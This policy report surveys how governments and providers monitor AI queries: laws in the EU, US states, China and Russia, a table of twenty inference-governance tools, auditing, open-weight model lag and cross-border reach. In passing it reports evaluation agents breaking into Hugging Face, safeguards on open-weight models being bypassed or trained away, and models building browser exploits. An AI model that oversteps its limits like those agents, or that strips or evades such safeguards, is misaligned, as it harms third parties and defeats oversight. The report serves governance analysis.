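The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online services to publish counts of how they moderate content, though the AI companies' figures are too inconsistent to compare. California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, has a more specific rule. Starting in July 2027, operators must tell the state each year how often they referred users to a crisis service. The reports must not identify anyone, but the count still depends on monitoring, because operators have to examine conversations to know when to make a referral.

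To interpret referral totals, a regulator would also need to know the number of conversations. If an operator made 2,000 referrals in 10 million conversations one year and 3,000 in 20 million the next, the total would rise by half while the rate fell from 200 to 150 per million. The rate could fall because users were less distressed or because the operator had made its classifier less sensitive, so the regulator would need to know about changes to the classifier as well.

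### Incident reports

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Starting in January 2027, New York's law will allow 72 hours. These laws apply to a query only if it contributes to one of the rare events they define. They would probably not have required Anthropic to report the scientists who sought help with the chikungunya virus, because Anthropic found no resulting harm.

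The EU has separate incident rules for models and for high-risk systems. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must already track and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice specifies an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Providers must keep the documentation for at least five years.

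The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and the companies that supply and use them to keep any logs under their control for at least six months. A system is high-risk if it is used for a sensitive purpose, such as hiring, or built into a product covered by EU safety law. A firm that used a hosted model to rank job applicants would therefore need logs from its ranking system, but the rule would not cover an employee who asked the same model about a headache.

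These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products.

It is less clear when incident reporting starts for high-risk systems. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same two dates, but Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems* lists the duty as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in regulated products. The sources apparently disagree because the EU postponed the chapter that defines high-risk systems, while incident reporting is in another chapter. The central bank's reading seems more workable, since a company can hardly report incidents involving high-risk systems before the definition applies.

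### A duty to monitor

An EU ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 comes close to requiring monitoring. It applies to AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the ban covers systems intended for this purpose and any system that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Those safeguards must reliably prevent the material and correct misuse that the provider observes or learns about from others.

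The regulation's preamble lists measures that could count, including prompt filters, content classifiers and abuse detection, but no single one is compulsory. A provider could rely on careful training and output filters instead of keeping logs, as long as its measures matched the state of the art and demonstrably worked. For a provider that controls its system through a website or platform, the preamble suggests ways to follow up and report misuse, within privacy law. The ban therefore applies to everyday requests to an image generator, but not to requests for help with malware.

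China imposes much broader duties on providers. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. If it finds a user doing something illegal, it must warn, restrict or cut off the user, and must keep records and report the matter. Separate rules on synthetic media require providers to verify users' identities and review what users enter and what the service generates.

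A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee says providers should scan prompts with keywords or classifiers and suspend a user who enters illegal or harmful material three times in a row or five times in a day.

Such a rule would affect innocent people differently depending on their work. Suppose someone sends 50 harmless queries a day and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them at random. The chance of reaching the limit of five flags in a day is about 1 in 7,000. For a security researcher whose harmless queries are flagged 10% of the time, which is close to the rates Google measured for harmless security questions, the chance is 57%.

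China's definition of illegal content also includes political speech, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. Screening that detects requests for malware can therefore also identify dissidents, and the provider must then report them to the authorities. A democracy could copy the procedure with a narrower list of offences, but a later government could expand the list without having to build a new monitoring system.

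Writing a standard for monitoring also takes time. In May 2023, the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for standards on high-risk AI, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

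### Direct access

Russia is the clearest example of direct access, though to phone calls and internet traffic rather than AI. Its laws require telecommunications companies to install equipment that lets the security service intercept traffic without showing the company a court order. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2015 that this arrangement lacked adequate safeguards against abuse.

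No American or EU law gives a government a continuous feed of everyone's chatbot queries. American police can get a wiretap order to intercept a suspect's communications in real time. A 1994 law requires phone companies to design their networks so that wiretaps are possible, but it exempts "information services", which probably include chatbots.

EU regulators can demand information and inspect premises. The 2026 regulation makes the AI Office, part of the European Commission, solely responsible for most systems whose provider also built the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT and Claude. The office can also impose fines. Once the high-risk rules apply, authorities will be able to ask providers for the logs of high-risk systems as well. An inspector could use these powers to examine how a provider monitors its users, but would need a reason for each request and could not simply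 watch the traffic.

The one real advantage of direct access would be that an agency could piece together a weapons project someone had divided among three providers, even though that person might look harmless to each. Providers can do some of this by sharing tips, as OpenAI did when it alerted Anthropic to a banned user's propaganda work.

A government feed would also attract spies. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers linked to the Chinese state broke into American phone companies in 2024 and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. A similar breach of a query feed could expose the medical and legal questions of millions of people.

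### The bills before Congress

By mid-September 2026, eleven AI bills had passed a committee of the US House of Representatives, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of the bills would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits.

The debate has since moved to three more ambitious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The three sponsors of the SAFE AI Act outlined it on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy,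 Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

Hashim and colleagues describe all three proposals as focused on models and the companies that develop them. Even the MONITOR Act, despite its name, is mainly a licensing scheme. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models, which doesn't require access to customers' chats. Liability could still lead to more monitoring, because a developer that had to pay for harm its agents caused would want to know what they were doing.

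| Rule | What it requires | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach everyday queries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Content-moderation statistics | In force | Only as totals |
| California SB 243 | Yearly count of crisis referrals | First reports due July 2027 | Yes, on companion chatbots |
| California SB 53 | Reports of critical safety incidents | In force | Only if they contribute to an incident |
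| New York RAISE Act | Reports of safety incidents | Applies from January 2027 | Only if they contribute to an incident |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Reports of serious incidents | In force | Only if they contribute to an incident |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Logs | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Only in high-risk uses |
| EU ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | Safeguards against producing it | In force | Yes, where a system can produce such material |
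| China's rules on generative AI and synthetic media | Screening, action against users and reports | In force | Yes, on public services |
| SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts | Testing of advanced models | Not passed | Not directly |

### Twenty tools for governing inference

Many of the tools a regulator might require already exist, because providers use them for billing and security. Ansari lists twenty and sorts them by purpose. Monitoring tools record what a system does, verification tools show whether those records are true, and enforcement tools limit what the system can do.

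Each tool has a readiness rating based on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS, mostly dated May 2026. "In use" means at least one major provider sells or runs the basic component. "Near-term" means two to three years away, and "research" means five to ten. "Speculative" tools exist only as ideas. The last column shows how many of twelve types of adversary the tool handles adequately.

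| Tool | Purpose | Readiness | Adequate against (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the tokens in each query | Monitoring | In use | 3 |
| Infer the type of work from which parts of a model activate | Monitoring | Near-term | 0 |
| Count reasoning tokens and reused text separately | Monitoring | In use | 3 |
| Record which region handled a query | Monitoring | In use | 2 |
| Identify the account and trace its requests | Monitoring | In use | 2 |
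| Measure the energy and cost of each query | Monitoring | Speculative | 0 |
| Prove that a model ran inside a sealed processor | Verification | Near-term | 2 |
| Prove mathematically which model produced an answer | Verification | Research | 0 |
| Attach a hardware-backed certificate to each answer | Verification | Research | 0 |
| Sign a model's reasoning and its calls to other software | Verification | In use | 5 |
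| Report the results of capability tests | Verification | In use | 4 |
| Log the documents a model retrieved | Verification | In use | 0 |
| Show a model's reasoning for inspection | Verification | In use | 2 |
| Control access customer by customer | Enforcement | In use | 3 |
| Filter outputs | Enforcement | In use | 2 |
| Restrict where inference runs | Enforcement | In use | 2 |
| Limit how fast a customer can send queries | Enforcement | In use | 2 |
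| Set rules for what an agent may do | Enforcement | In use | 2 |
| Isolate the software an agent uses | Enforcement | In use | 2 |
| Suspend a customer or shut down a model | Enforcement | In use | 2 |

Fifteen of the twenty instruments are in use. A national regulator could use seven as its main instruments: counting tokens, identifying accounts, controlling access, filtering outputs, restricting where inference runs, limiting query rates and suspending service. Cloud platforms could rely on ten, because every request they serve passes through their own systems.

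The twelve adversaries combine four roles with three levels of skill and resources. The roles are the developer, the operator that runs the model, the user, and someone who retrains the model to remove its safeguards. Thirteen of the tools are adequate against a low-capability user, six against a medium-capability user, and three against a high-capability user, such as an intelligence service with an account.

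None of the twenty tools is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. The state controls the servers, so it can switch off the filters, falsify the token counts and ignore an order to suspend a customer. Ansari rates seventeen of the tools inadequate in this case. The other three (sealed processors, signatures and rate limits) offer partial protection. A state could still try to compromise the keys behind the first two, and a rate limit affects it only if it also needs a commercial platform.

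Retraining a hosted model to stop refusing can remove the safeguards its developer built in. A separate classifier on the provider's servers can survive retraining, as can the provider's power to close the account. A regulator worried about retraining should therefore require at least some safeguards outside the model.

### How far to trust the ratings

The ratings are one author's judgements. A second person independently rated the readiness of seven tools and agreed on five. On the other two, the second rater was more cautious by one step.

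Researchers often measure such agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement was 5 out of 7, or 71%. Chance agreement was high, at about 39%, because most of the tools belong in the "in use" category. Kappa was therefore about 0.53, usually called moderate. Weighted kappa, which penalises near misses less than large disagreements, was 0.74, usually called substantial. Ansari chose the weighted version in advance but warns that changing one rating would move it by about 0.13.

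Nobody re-rated the adversary scores, so the sequence of thirteen, six, three and none has no independent check. Some scores are also hard to explain. Sealed processors are rated adequate against a medium-capability operator but only partly effective against a low-capability one, although anything that stops a stronger adversary should also stop a weaker one. Test reports get the top score against people who retrain models, even though, as Ansari acknowledges, such a person could decline to run the test or submit a different model.

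"Adequate" also means that a tool performs its intended function, which may not include stopping misuse. Signatures rate well against every user because nobody can forge them without the key. But a user who gets malware from a model doesn't need to forge anything, and the signed record of the exchange would be genuine.

The pattern is more believable than the exact numbers because it follows from who controls the machines. A user has to go through the provider's systems, whereas a state with its own servers does not. A second rater might count eleven or fifteen instead of thirteen, but would be unlikely to find a provider-run filter that works on a computer the provider can't reach.

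### One rule, four kinds of filter

Ansari shows why a law requiring every provider to filter harmful outputs would mean different things at different companies. AWS sells a filter that customers can adjust. Anthropic runs its own filter on its servers. OpenAI offers a free moderation service that developers call separately, and Google lets customers choose among five blocking levels for each of four types of harm.

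If a customer did not buy AWS's filter, or chose Google's weakest setting, it would be unclear whether the provider had complied. Besides its moderation service, OpenAI runs classifiers that developers cannot switch off, so an inspector who looked only at the moderation service would underestimate the company's safeguards. A rule that required every provider to copy Anthropic's design would be clearer, but could prevent the others from using something better.

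The same problem affects rules about records. Anthropic lets customers see a model's reasoning, while OpenAI shows only summaries. Google displays the reasoning in its own console but sends outside software only a signature. If a law required customers to keep a model's reasoning, some couldn't comply because they never receive it. Queries can also pass through two sets of safeguards. Google scans images sent to Claude on its platform for child sexual abuse, in addition to Anthropic's own checks, so the same image might be blocked on Google's platform and accepted elsewhere.

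A regulator could set a target for results, such as catching 90% of requests for help with cyberattacks, instead of prescribing a design. Whether a provider met the target would depend on the test. Google's probe, for instance, would pass if the test used short attack requests and fail if it used attacks rewritten to avoid detection. The regulator would also need to limit false positives, because a provider could otherwise reach 90% by blocking most security questions.

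The EU's phrase "reasonable and adequate" allows providers to use different designs and adopt better methods, but it leaves them less certain, and regulators have to judge each system individually. Judging a system is easier under a ban on one type of image, because an inspector can try to produce it, than under a general duty to detect misuse.

### Who checks the provider?

Nearly everything outsiders know about monitoring comes from the companies that do it. All four forms of state use depend on that information to some extent.

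Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, as part of a voluntary accord signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, according to Reuters, so firms are supposed to choose an auditor before they know what standards the auditor will apply. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can also favour a lenient one, a familiar problem in financial auditing.

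Of the proposals before Congress, MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent verification organisations, while SAFE would have the government do the testing. Government evaluators wouldn't depend on the company for fees, but they would need scarce technical skills. People who work inside a company for years can also come to share its point of view.

The EU's Digital Services Act has required independent annual audits of the largest online platforms and search engines since 2023. The requirement applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU once the Commission has designated them. Under the 2026 regulation, if an AI system qualifies as one of these services or is embedded in one, regulators should start with those audits and the accompanying risk assessments.

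An auditor would also need a good way to find out what a provider misses. Reading a random sample of unflagged accounts would rarely work. If one unflagged account in 100,000 were malicious, a sample of 10,000 would have only about a 10% chance of containing a malicious account, and the auditor would have read thousands of innocent people's chats.

Planted tests would be more efficient and more private. The auditor could open 200 accounts that look ordinary, send realistic attacks from them and count how many of the accounts the provider catches. If it caught 160, its recall on those attacks would be 80%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. The provider must not know which accounts belong to the auditor. The test would measure performance only against attacks the auditor had thought of, but every provider would face the same test, and no figure published now comes from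 a test common to all providers.

Auditors would also need to learn about failures that a company would rather hide. Ansari suggests borrowing from aviation, where independent bodies investigate accidents and reporting is kept separate from legal liability. Pilots and engineers are more willing to admit mistakes when the report won't be used to punish them. An AI provider that missed a dangerous user might be more open with an investigator that couldn't fine it. Victims would still need another way to hold the company responsible.

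### When the developer is the user

Monitoring customers' queries doesn't cover a company's own use of its models. The company's researchers may use a model months before customers can, sometimes with fewer restrictions, and the company may run thousands of automated agents internally at once.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No customer had sent the queries, so a regulator with access to every customer's chats would have learned nothing about the break-in from those chats.

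Monitoring a company's own use of its models is in some ways easier to justify than monitoring its customers' use. Employees who use a model at work have weaker privacy claims than people who ask a chatbot about their health, and most internal queries come from software. But the company is both the operator and the user, so it can alter the logs, exempt a project or switch off a filter that slows its researchers down. An outside check therefore matters more for internal use than for customer use, where the user's interests usually differ from the provider's.

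The summaries of internal risks that California requires do not let the state see the activity itself. The SAFE AI Act would go further by requiring tests before a company used a model internally. It would also let the government's AI evaluation centre require "meaningful human oversight" and limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, which Hashim and colleagues say could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months, which would be July 2028 even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027.

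## How much use escapes monitoring when people run models themselves?

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, no provider receives the queries, so nobody knows how much use escapes monitoring this way. The capabilities of these models are easier to estimate. The best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by roughly three to seven months, and models small enough for a gaming computer trail by about a year. People who make sexual abuse imagery already use local models, while many hackers and propagandists still use hosted ones.

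### What local deployment removes

The property manager who uploaded a lease to a contract app could instead download a model and run it on an office computer, so the lease would never leave the office. No account would connect the questions to a name or payment card, no provider would keep a log for a reviewer to reread or the police to request, no outside classifier would screen the questions, and no company could cut off access. Someone forging leases would get the same privacy. The police could still seize the computer, but they would first need a reason to suspect its owner.

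The developer also loses the ability to fix or withdraw the model once people have downloaded copies. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, describes this loss as permanent in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

A model trained to refuse harmful requests keeps that training when people download its weights, but AISI notes that they can often reverse it easily, and that some models have weak safeguards from the start. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues wrote for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's Chinese developer,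 Z.ai, but AISI also met few obstacles when it tested other recent open-weight models.

Whoever runs the machine can still monitor local use. A hospital with its own servers might log every query and screen it with a classifier. But the operator decides whether to do this, and a criminal operator can choose not to.

Most local use is probably innocent. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without any signal, because the model runs on the phone. A hosted model would be useless to them. Restricting open-weight models would therefore prevent a good deal of harmless use. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in 2026 and decided against it.

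### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones by taking an open-weight model's test score and looking up when a hosted model first reached it. Raschka (2026) did this on 3 December 2026 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

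These figures depend on the day of measurement. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the lag behind the best existing model could be longer.

Other estimates of overall capability are similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

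Hacking ability is more relevant to misuse. AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short security tasks, and it performed about as well as hosted models released four months earlier. AISI also had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got as far as a hosted model released just under seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. No one was defending the simulated network, and AISI considers this test weaker evidence than the first because it used fewer scenarios.

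Epoch AI estimates that GLM-5.3, which followed in August, lags by six to seven months in hacking ability, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI warns that past lags don't show whether open-weight models will catch up as quickly with the unusually large advances that two hosted models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

Models that fit on one consumer graphics card are further behind the best hosted models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best hosted models of six to twelve months earlier. It said the lag in real use may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests.

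Epoch AI's 2026 scores suggest that the gap has not closed. A hosted version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a 35-billion-parameter model from February 2026, scored 144.9, while OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 147.3. These scores put Qwen at least ten months behind, although their margins of error overlap. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, the engineer Ahmad Osman forecasts a longer lag. He expects a model running on a single gaming card to match GLM-5.2 in late 2027, about 18 months after GLM-5.2's release, and calls this estimate conservative.

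### A head start of a few months

Providers of hosted models can monitor all use of a capability only until a comparable open-weight model appears. Suppose a hosted model is the first that can reliably help an amateur break into a company's network. For about five months, anyone who wants that help has to send queries to a provider. Then someone releases an open-weight model that can do the same, and the provider sees only the queries of people who still use the hosted one.

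Some months later, a much smaller model can do it too. The table uses round figures from the estimates above.

| Time since a hosted model first had the capability | What a user needs | Who outside could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 5 months | An account | The provider |
| About 5 to 12 months | A server with several AI chips, owned or rented | The company renting out the server |
| After about 12 months | A gaming computer | Nobody |

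The head start helps defenders if they use it. Claude Mythos Preview could build complete cyberattacks without human help, and Anthropic initially limited it to trusted organisations. Those organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks, came out about four months after Mythos Preview.

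Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox's security fixes before every user receives the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) shows that GLM-5.3 could identify the flaws from such fixes and build attacks on the versions people were still using. It succeeded against six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. An attacker could have read the files on a user's computer just by getting the user to open a malicious web page.

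Mozilla could shorten that period by shipping fixes sooner after publishing them. A short head start is less useful in biology than in software because defences take much longer to prepare. If a model gave useful help with a new pathogen, five months would probably not be enough to develop, test and stockpile a vaccine.

Hosted models also keep improving, so monitoring always covers the newest few months of capabilities. A provider that watched for amateur network attacks last year might now have to watch for something more serious. But last year's capabilities can still cause harm once people can download models that have them, and those people can avoid monitoring by running the models themselves.

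### What fits on which machine

The hardware a model needs depends mainly on how much memory its weights take up:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits. People who run models themselves commonly compress this to four bits, which usually loses a little accuracy. At four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes 500 gigabytes.

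| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | One gaming card with 32 GB |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | One data-centre chip with 80 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | At least four data-centre chips with 141 GB each |

A model also needs working memory for the conversation. A typical 30-billion-parameter model might use about 0.1 megabytes per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens would take about 10 gigabytes. With the weights, the total is 25 gigabytes, which still fits on the gaming card. The trillion-parameter model needs working memory too, and its operator may want to serve several people at once, so it usually runs on an eight-chip server, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

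Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which about 55 billion are active at a time. This saves computing but not memory, because the next token may use different parameters. At four bits per parameter, Ergo's weights take 550 gigabytes, about 17 times the memory of the gaming card.

### Do serious users need a data centre?

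Because of these costs, serious users will probably run models in data centres, where someone might notice them. Ord makes the same argument about inference scaling, but the cost is a bigger obstacle for some jobs than for others.

A computer has to read the active weights from memory for every token it generates, which sets a maximum speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory speed ÷ size of the active weights

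A good gaming graphics card reads about 1,800 gigabytes per second from its memory. To run a 30-billion-parameter model that uses all its weights for every token, the card must read 15 gigabytes per token, so it could generate at most 120 tokens per second. At that speed, an answer of 100,000 tokens, most of them reasoning, would take about 14 minutes.

Someone could also run Ergo without any AI chips, on a workstation with enough ordinary memory. If that memory delivered 400 gigabytes per second, the model could generate at most about 15 tokens per second, because each token requires reading the 27.5 gigabytes of active weights. The same long answer would take nearly two hours. That would be too slow for a business to serve thousands of customers, but a person with one hard question could tolerate the wait.

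Long automated attacks are more demanding. AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens for one attempt on its simulated network. Generating that many at 15 tokens per second would take about 11 weeks, though an attempt would take less time because the model reads many of the tokens, which is faster than writing them. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a hosted service would charge $46 for the same amount of work by GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro. Most people would choose the hosted service at those prices if running the model themselves meant waiting for weeks.

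People who pay a hosted service to run an open-weight model can still be monitored. Companies such as Fireworks and Together run other developers' open-weight models on their own servers, so they could log and screen the text they process, like any other provider. They can choose whether to do so unless the law requires it.

Extra computing can also make up for a weaker model. Goemans and colleagues report that the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. An attacker could easily afford the extra tokens.

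### What a landlord of computing power can see

Some people will run an open-weight model on rented chips, which gives them the speed of a data centre without a provider reading their text. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that companies renting out chips secure AI systems against theft, keep records of customers' use, verify who customers are and what type of work they do, and refuse service to those who break the rules.

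A chip rental company's records might show that a customer ran inference on eight chips for 40 hours, but not whether the model summarised leases or wrote malware, or whether the customer had removed the model's safeguards. Checking this would require access to the customer's code and data, or sealed processors that let the customer prove these details.

Even the type of work may be uncertain if a customer wants to hide it. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) notes that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but that researchers have not systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work.

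A know-your-customer rule would add the customer's identity to these records. Before renting out a large amount of computing power, a company would have to check who the customer is, who owns the business and what the chips are for, much as a bank checks a new account holder. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, included a duty to verify foreign customers. Ansari describes a lighter proposal by Egan and Heim, in which companies would count each customer's chip-hours, without looking at data or code, and raise a warning as the total approached a legal threshold.

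Such a rule could help investigators who had traced an attack to a rented server identify the customer. It could also keep out customers already banned for misuse. But it would be a poor way to detect misuse, since the company renting out the server would know who its customers were but not what they asked the model.

It is also hard to set a useful threshold. *Governing Through the Cloud* focuses on customers whose work costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but GLM-5.3 built a working Firefox attack for about $1,000. The 2023 order also required reporting for clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A server with eight current data-centre chips performs roughly 8×10¹⁵, about 12,500 times fewer. A threshold low enough to cover that server would also cover thousands of start-ups and university laboratories.

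Customers can also split their work among several companies so that none sees the total. A shared register would prevent this, but it would create a central record of who rents computing power and would miss companies in countries that don't take part. *Governing Through the Cloud* acknowledges that the scheme depends on international adoption and that it could make American companies' services harder to sell abroad.

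None of this applies to people who own their hardware. Researchers have proposed chips that count their own operations, but Ansari finds no working version suitable for regulation. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and wide adoption another four. Even then, the chips would reveal only how much computation was done. Know-your-customer rules would therefore be most useful during the middle period in the table, when a model with a given capability can be downloaded but still needs a server to run.

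### Has misuse moved?

The clearest evidence that people are moving to local models concerns child sexual abuse imagery. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes such images, reported that more than 20,000 AI-generated images had been posted to a single dark-web forum in one month. It warned that offenders could legally download all the software they needed and produce images offline, with no opportunity for detection.

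The IWF found about 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, according to *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026). This is a 26,385% increase, which is so large because the 2024 count was so small. These counts include only videos that analysts found, which may be a small fraction of those that exist, and they do not show how many were made with local models.

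Other evidence links abusive images to open-weight models more directly. Mai and colleagues cite a study that found 35,000 add-on files on public model-sharing sites, each able to adapt an image model to produce intimate images of particular people without their consent. People can make these files on consumer hardware, but the files work only with a model whose weights the user or a service can modify.

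It makes sense that this kind of misuse moved early to models people run themselves. Stable Diffusion, the open-weight image model that became popular in 2022, had only about a billion parameters, so it ran on an ordinary gaming graphics card. Major providers also forbid such images, which gives offenders a strong reason to leave hosted services. Monitoring stopped providing a head start on this capability years ago.

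Yet many people who want such images still use hosted services. Mai and colleagues cite a report that websites offering to "nudify" photographs of real people receive more than 40 million unique visitors a month. Not every visitor makes an image, but plenty of people apparently prefer a website to installing a model. The operators of these sites could monitor users but have little interest in doing so. Lawmakers can act against the operators instead, as Minnesota has by banning nudification. The ban exempts services that require technical skill from the user, so it may not reach many of the tools people run themselves.

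When people run models on their own computers, the law has to focus on what they possess. In 2026, England and Wales made it a crime to create, possess or distribute an image generator made for producing child sexual abuse material. The police could enforce this after seizing a computer, even if nobody had monitored the queries run on it.

Evidence is mixed on whether hackers avoid monitoring by running models themselves. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware, which it linked to the Russian state group APT28, that used an open-weight Qwen model to write its commands. The malware sent its requests to a service hosted by Hugging Face, which could have blocked them, instead of running the model on the victim's computer. A month later the security company ESET reported ransomware built around a small open-weight OpenAI model that people can run locally. The ransomware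 was a research project at New York University, so it showed that local models could power ransomware, but not that criminals were using them.

Anthropic's own cases include both local and hosted use. The finished surveillance platform in Mali used local models, though its designer had relied on Claude. The Chinese state-sponsored hackers of 2025 used Claude Code, though they could presumably have afforded their own servers. Others stole access keys or opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to reach Claude, which they would have had little reason to do if a downloadable model had been as good and convenient.

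This evidence comes mostly from companies that run hosted models, which cannot see misuse on other people's computers. If half of all criminal use had moved to local models, their reports might look much the same. Download counts don't show how many people use a model, because one person can download it and copy it for a hundred others. Mai and colleagues add that much of the information on model-sharing sites is self-reported and easy to falsify, and that it disappears when models move to private forums. Seized computers would be a better source, since investigators could see which models a suspect had used, but they would only cover suspects who were caught.

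The threat reports may also be out of date. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work after its release in January 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks for which companies pay Anthropic. Writing malware requires similar skills. Criminals who stayed with hosted models in 2025 because open models were too weak have had less reason to stay since the summer of 2026.

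## How far does monitoring reach across borders?

The company that answers a query may be in a different country from the user, and so may the servers and the maker of the chips. Each country's government can compel different things, and often the government that can read the query has no power over the person who sent it.

### One query in four countries

Suppose an engineer in Brazil asks a French company's chatbot how to get past the password on a water pump's controller. The company runs its model in a rented data centre in Malaysia, on chips from the American company Nvidia.

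Suppose an engineer in Brazil uses a chatbot whose provider is in France. Brazilian police can seize the engineer's laptop, and Brazilian courts can order local internet providers and app stores to block the chatbot. In 2024 a Brazilian judge blocked the social network X for more than a month, until it paid its fines and appointed a legal representative in the country. To get the engineer's chat from the French provider, Brazil would normally have to ask France for legal assistance. That often takes months, and a provider that keeps logs for 30 days may have deleted the chat by then.

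France can order the provider to hand over the chat or change how it monitors users, even though the servers are in Malaysia. Malaysia can inspect the data centre, seize machines or shut the service down, but any stored chats are probably encrypted. The United States can only decide which data centres get Nvidia's chips and on what conditions. It can't get the chat from Nvidia, because Nvidia never receives it.

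| Country | Connection to the query | What it can compel | Can it get the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | The user | Seizure of the laptop, blocking of the service | From the laptop, or with France's help |
| France | The provider | Disclosure of chats, changes to monitoring | Yes, if the provider kept it |
| Malaysia | The data centre | Inspection, seizure, shutdown | Only if it can decrypt it |
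| United States | The chip maker | Limits on chip exports | No |

Many real queries involve fewer countries, because ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all come from American companies and run mostly on American-designed chips. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, requires American providers to hand over data they control, wherever it is stored, if US authorities have the right legal order. If the engineer had used Claude, US authorities could use a warrant to obtain the chat in Malaysia. If another country's privacy law forbade the disclosure, the provider might have to break one law to obey the other.

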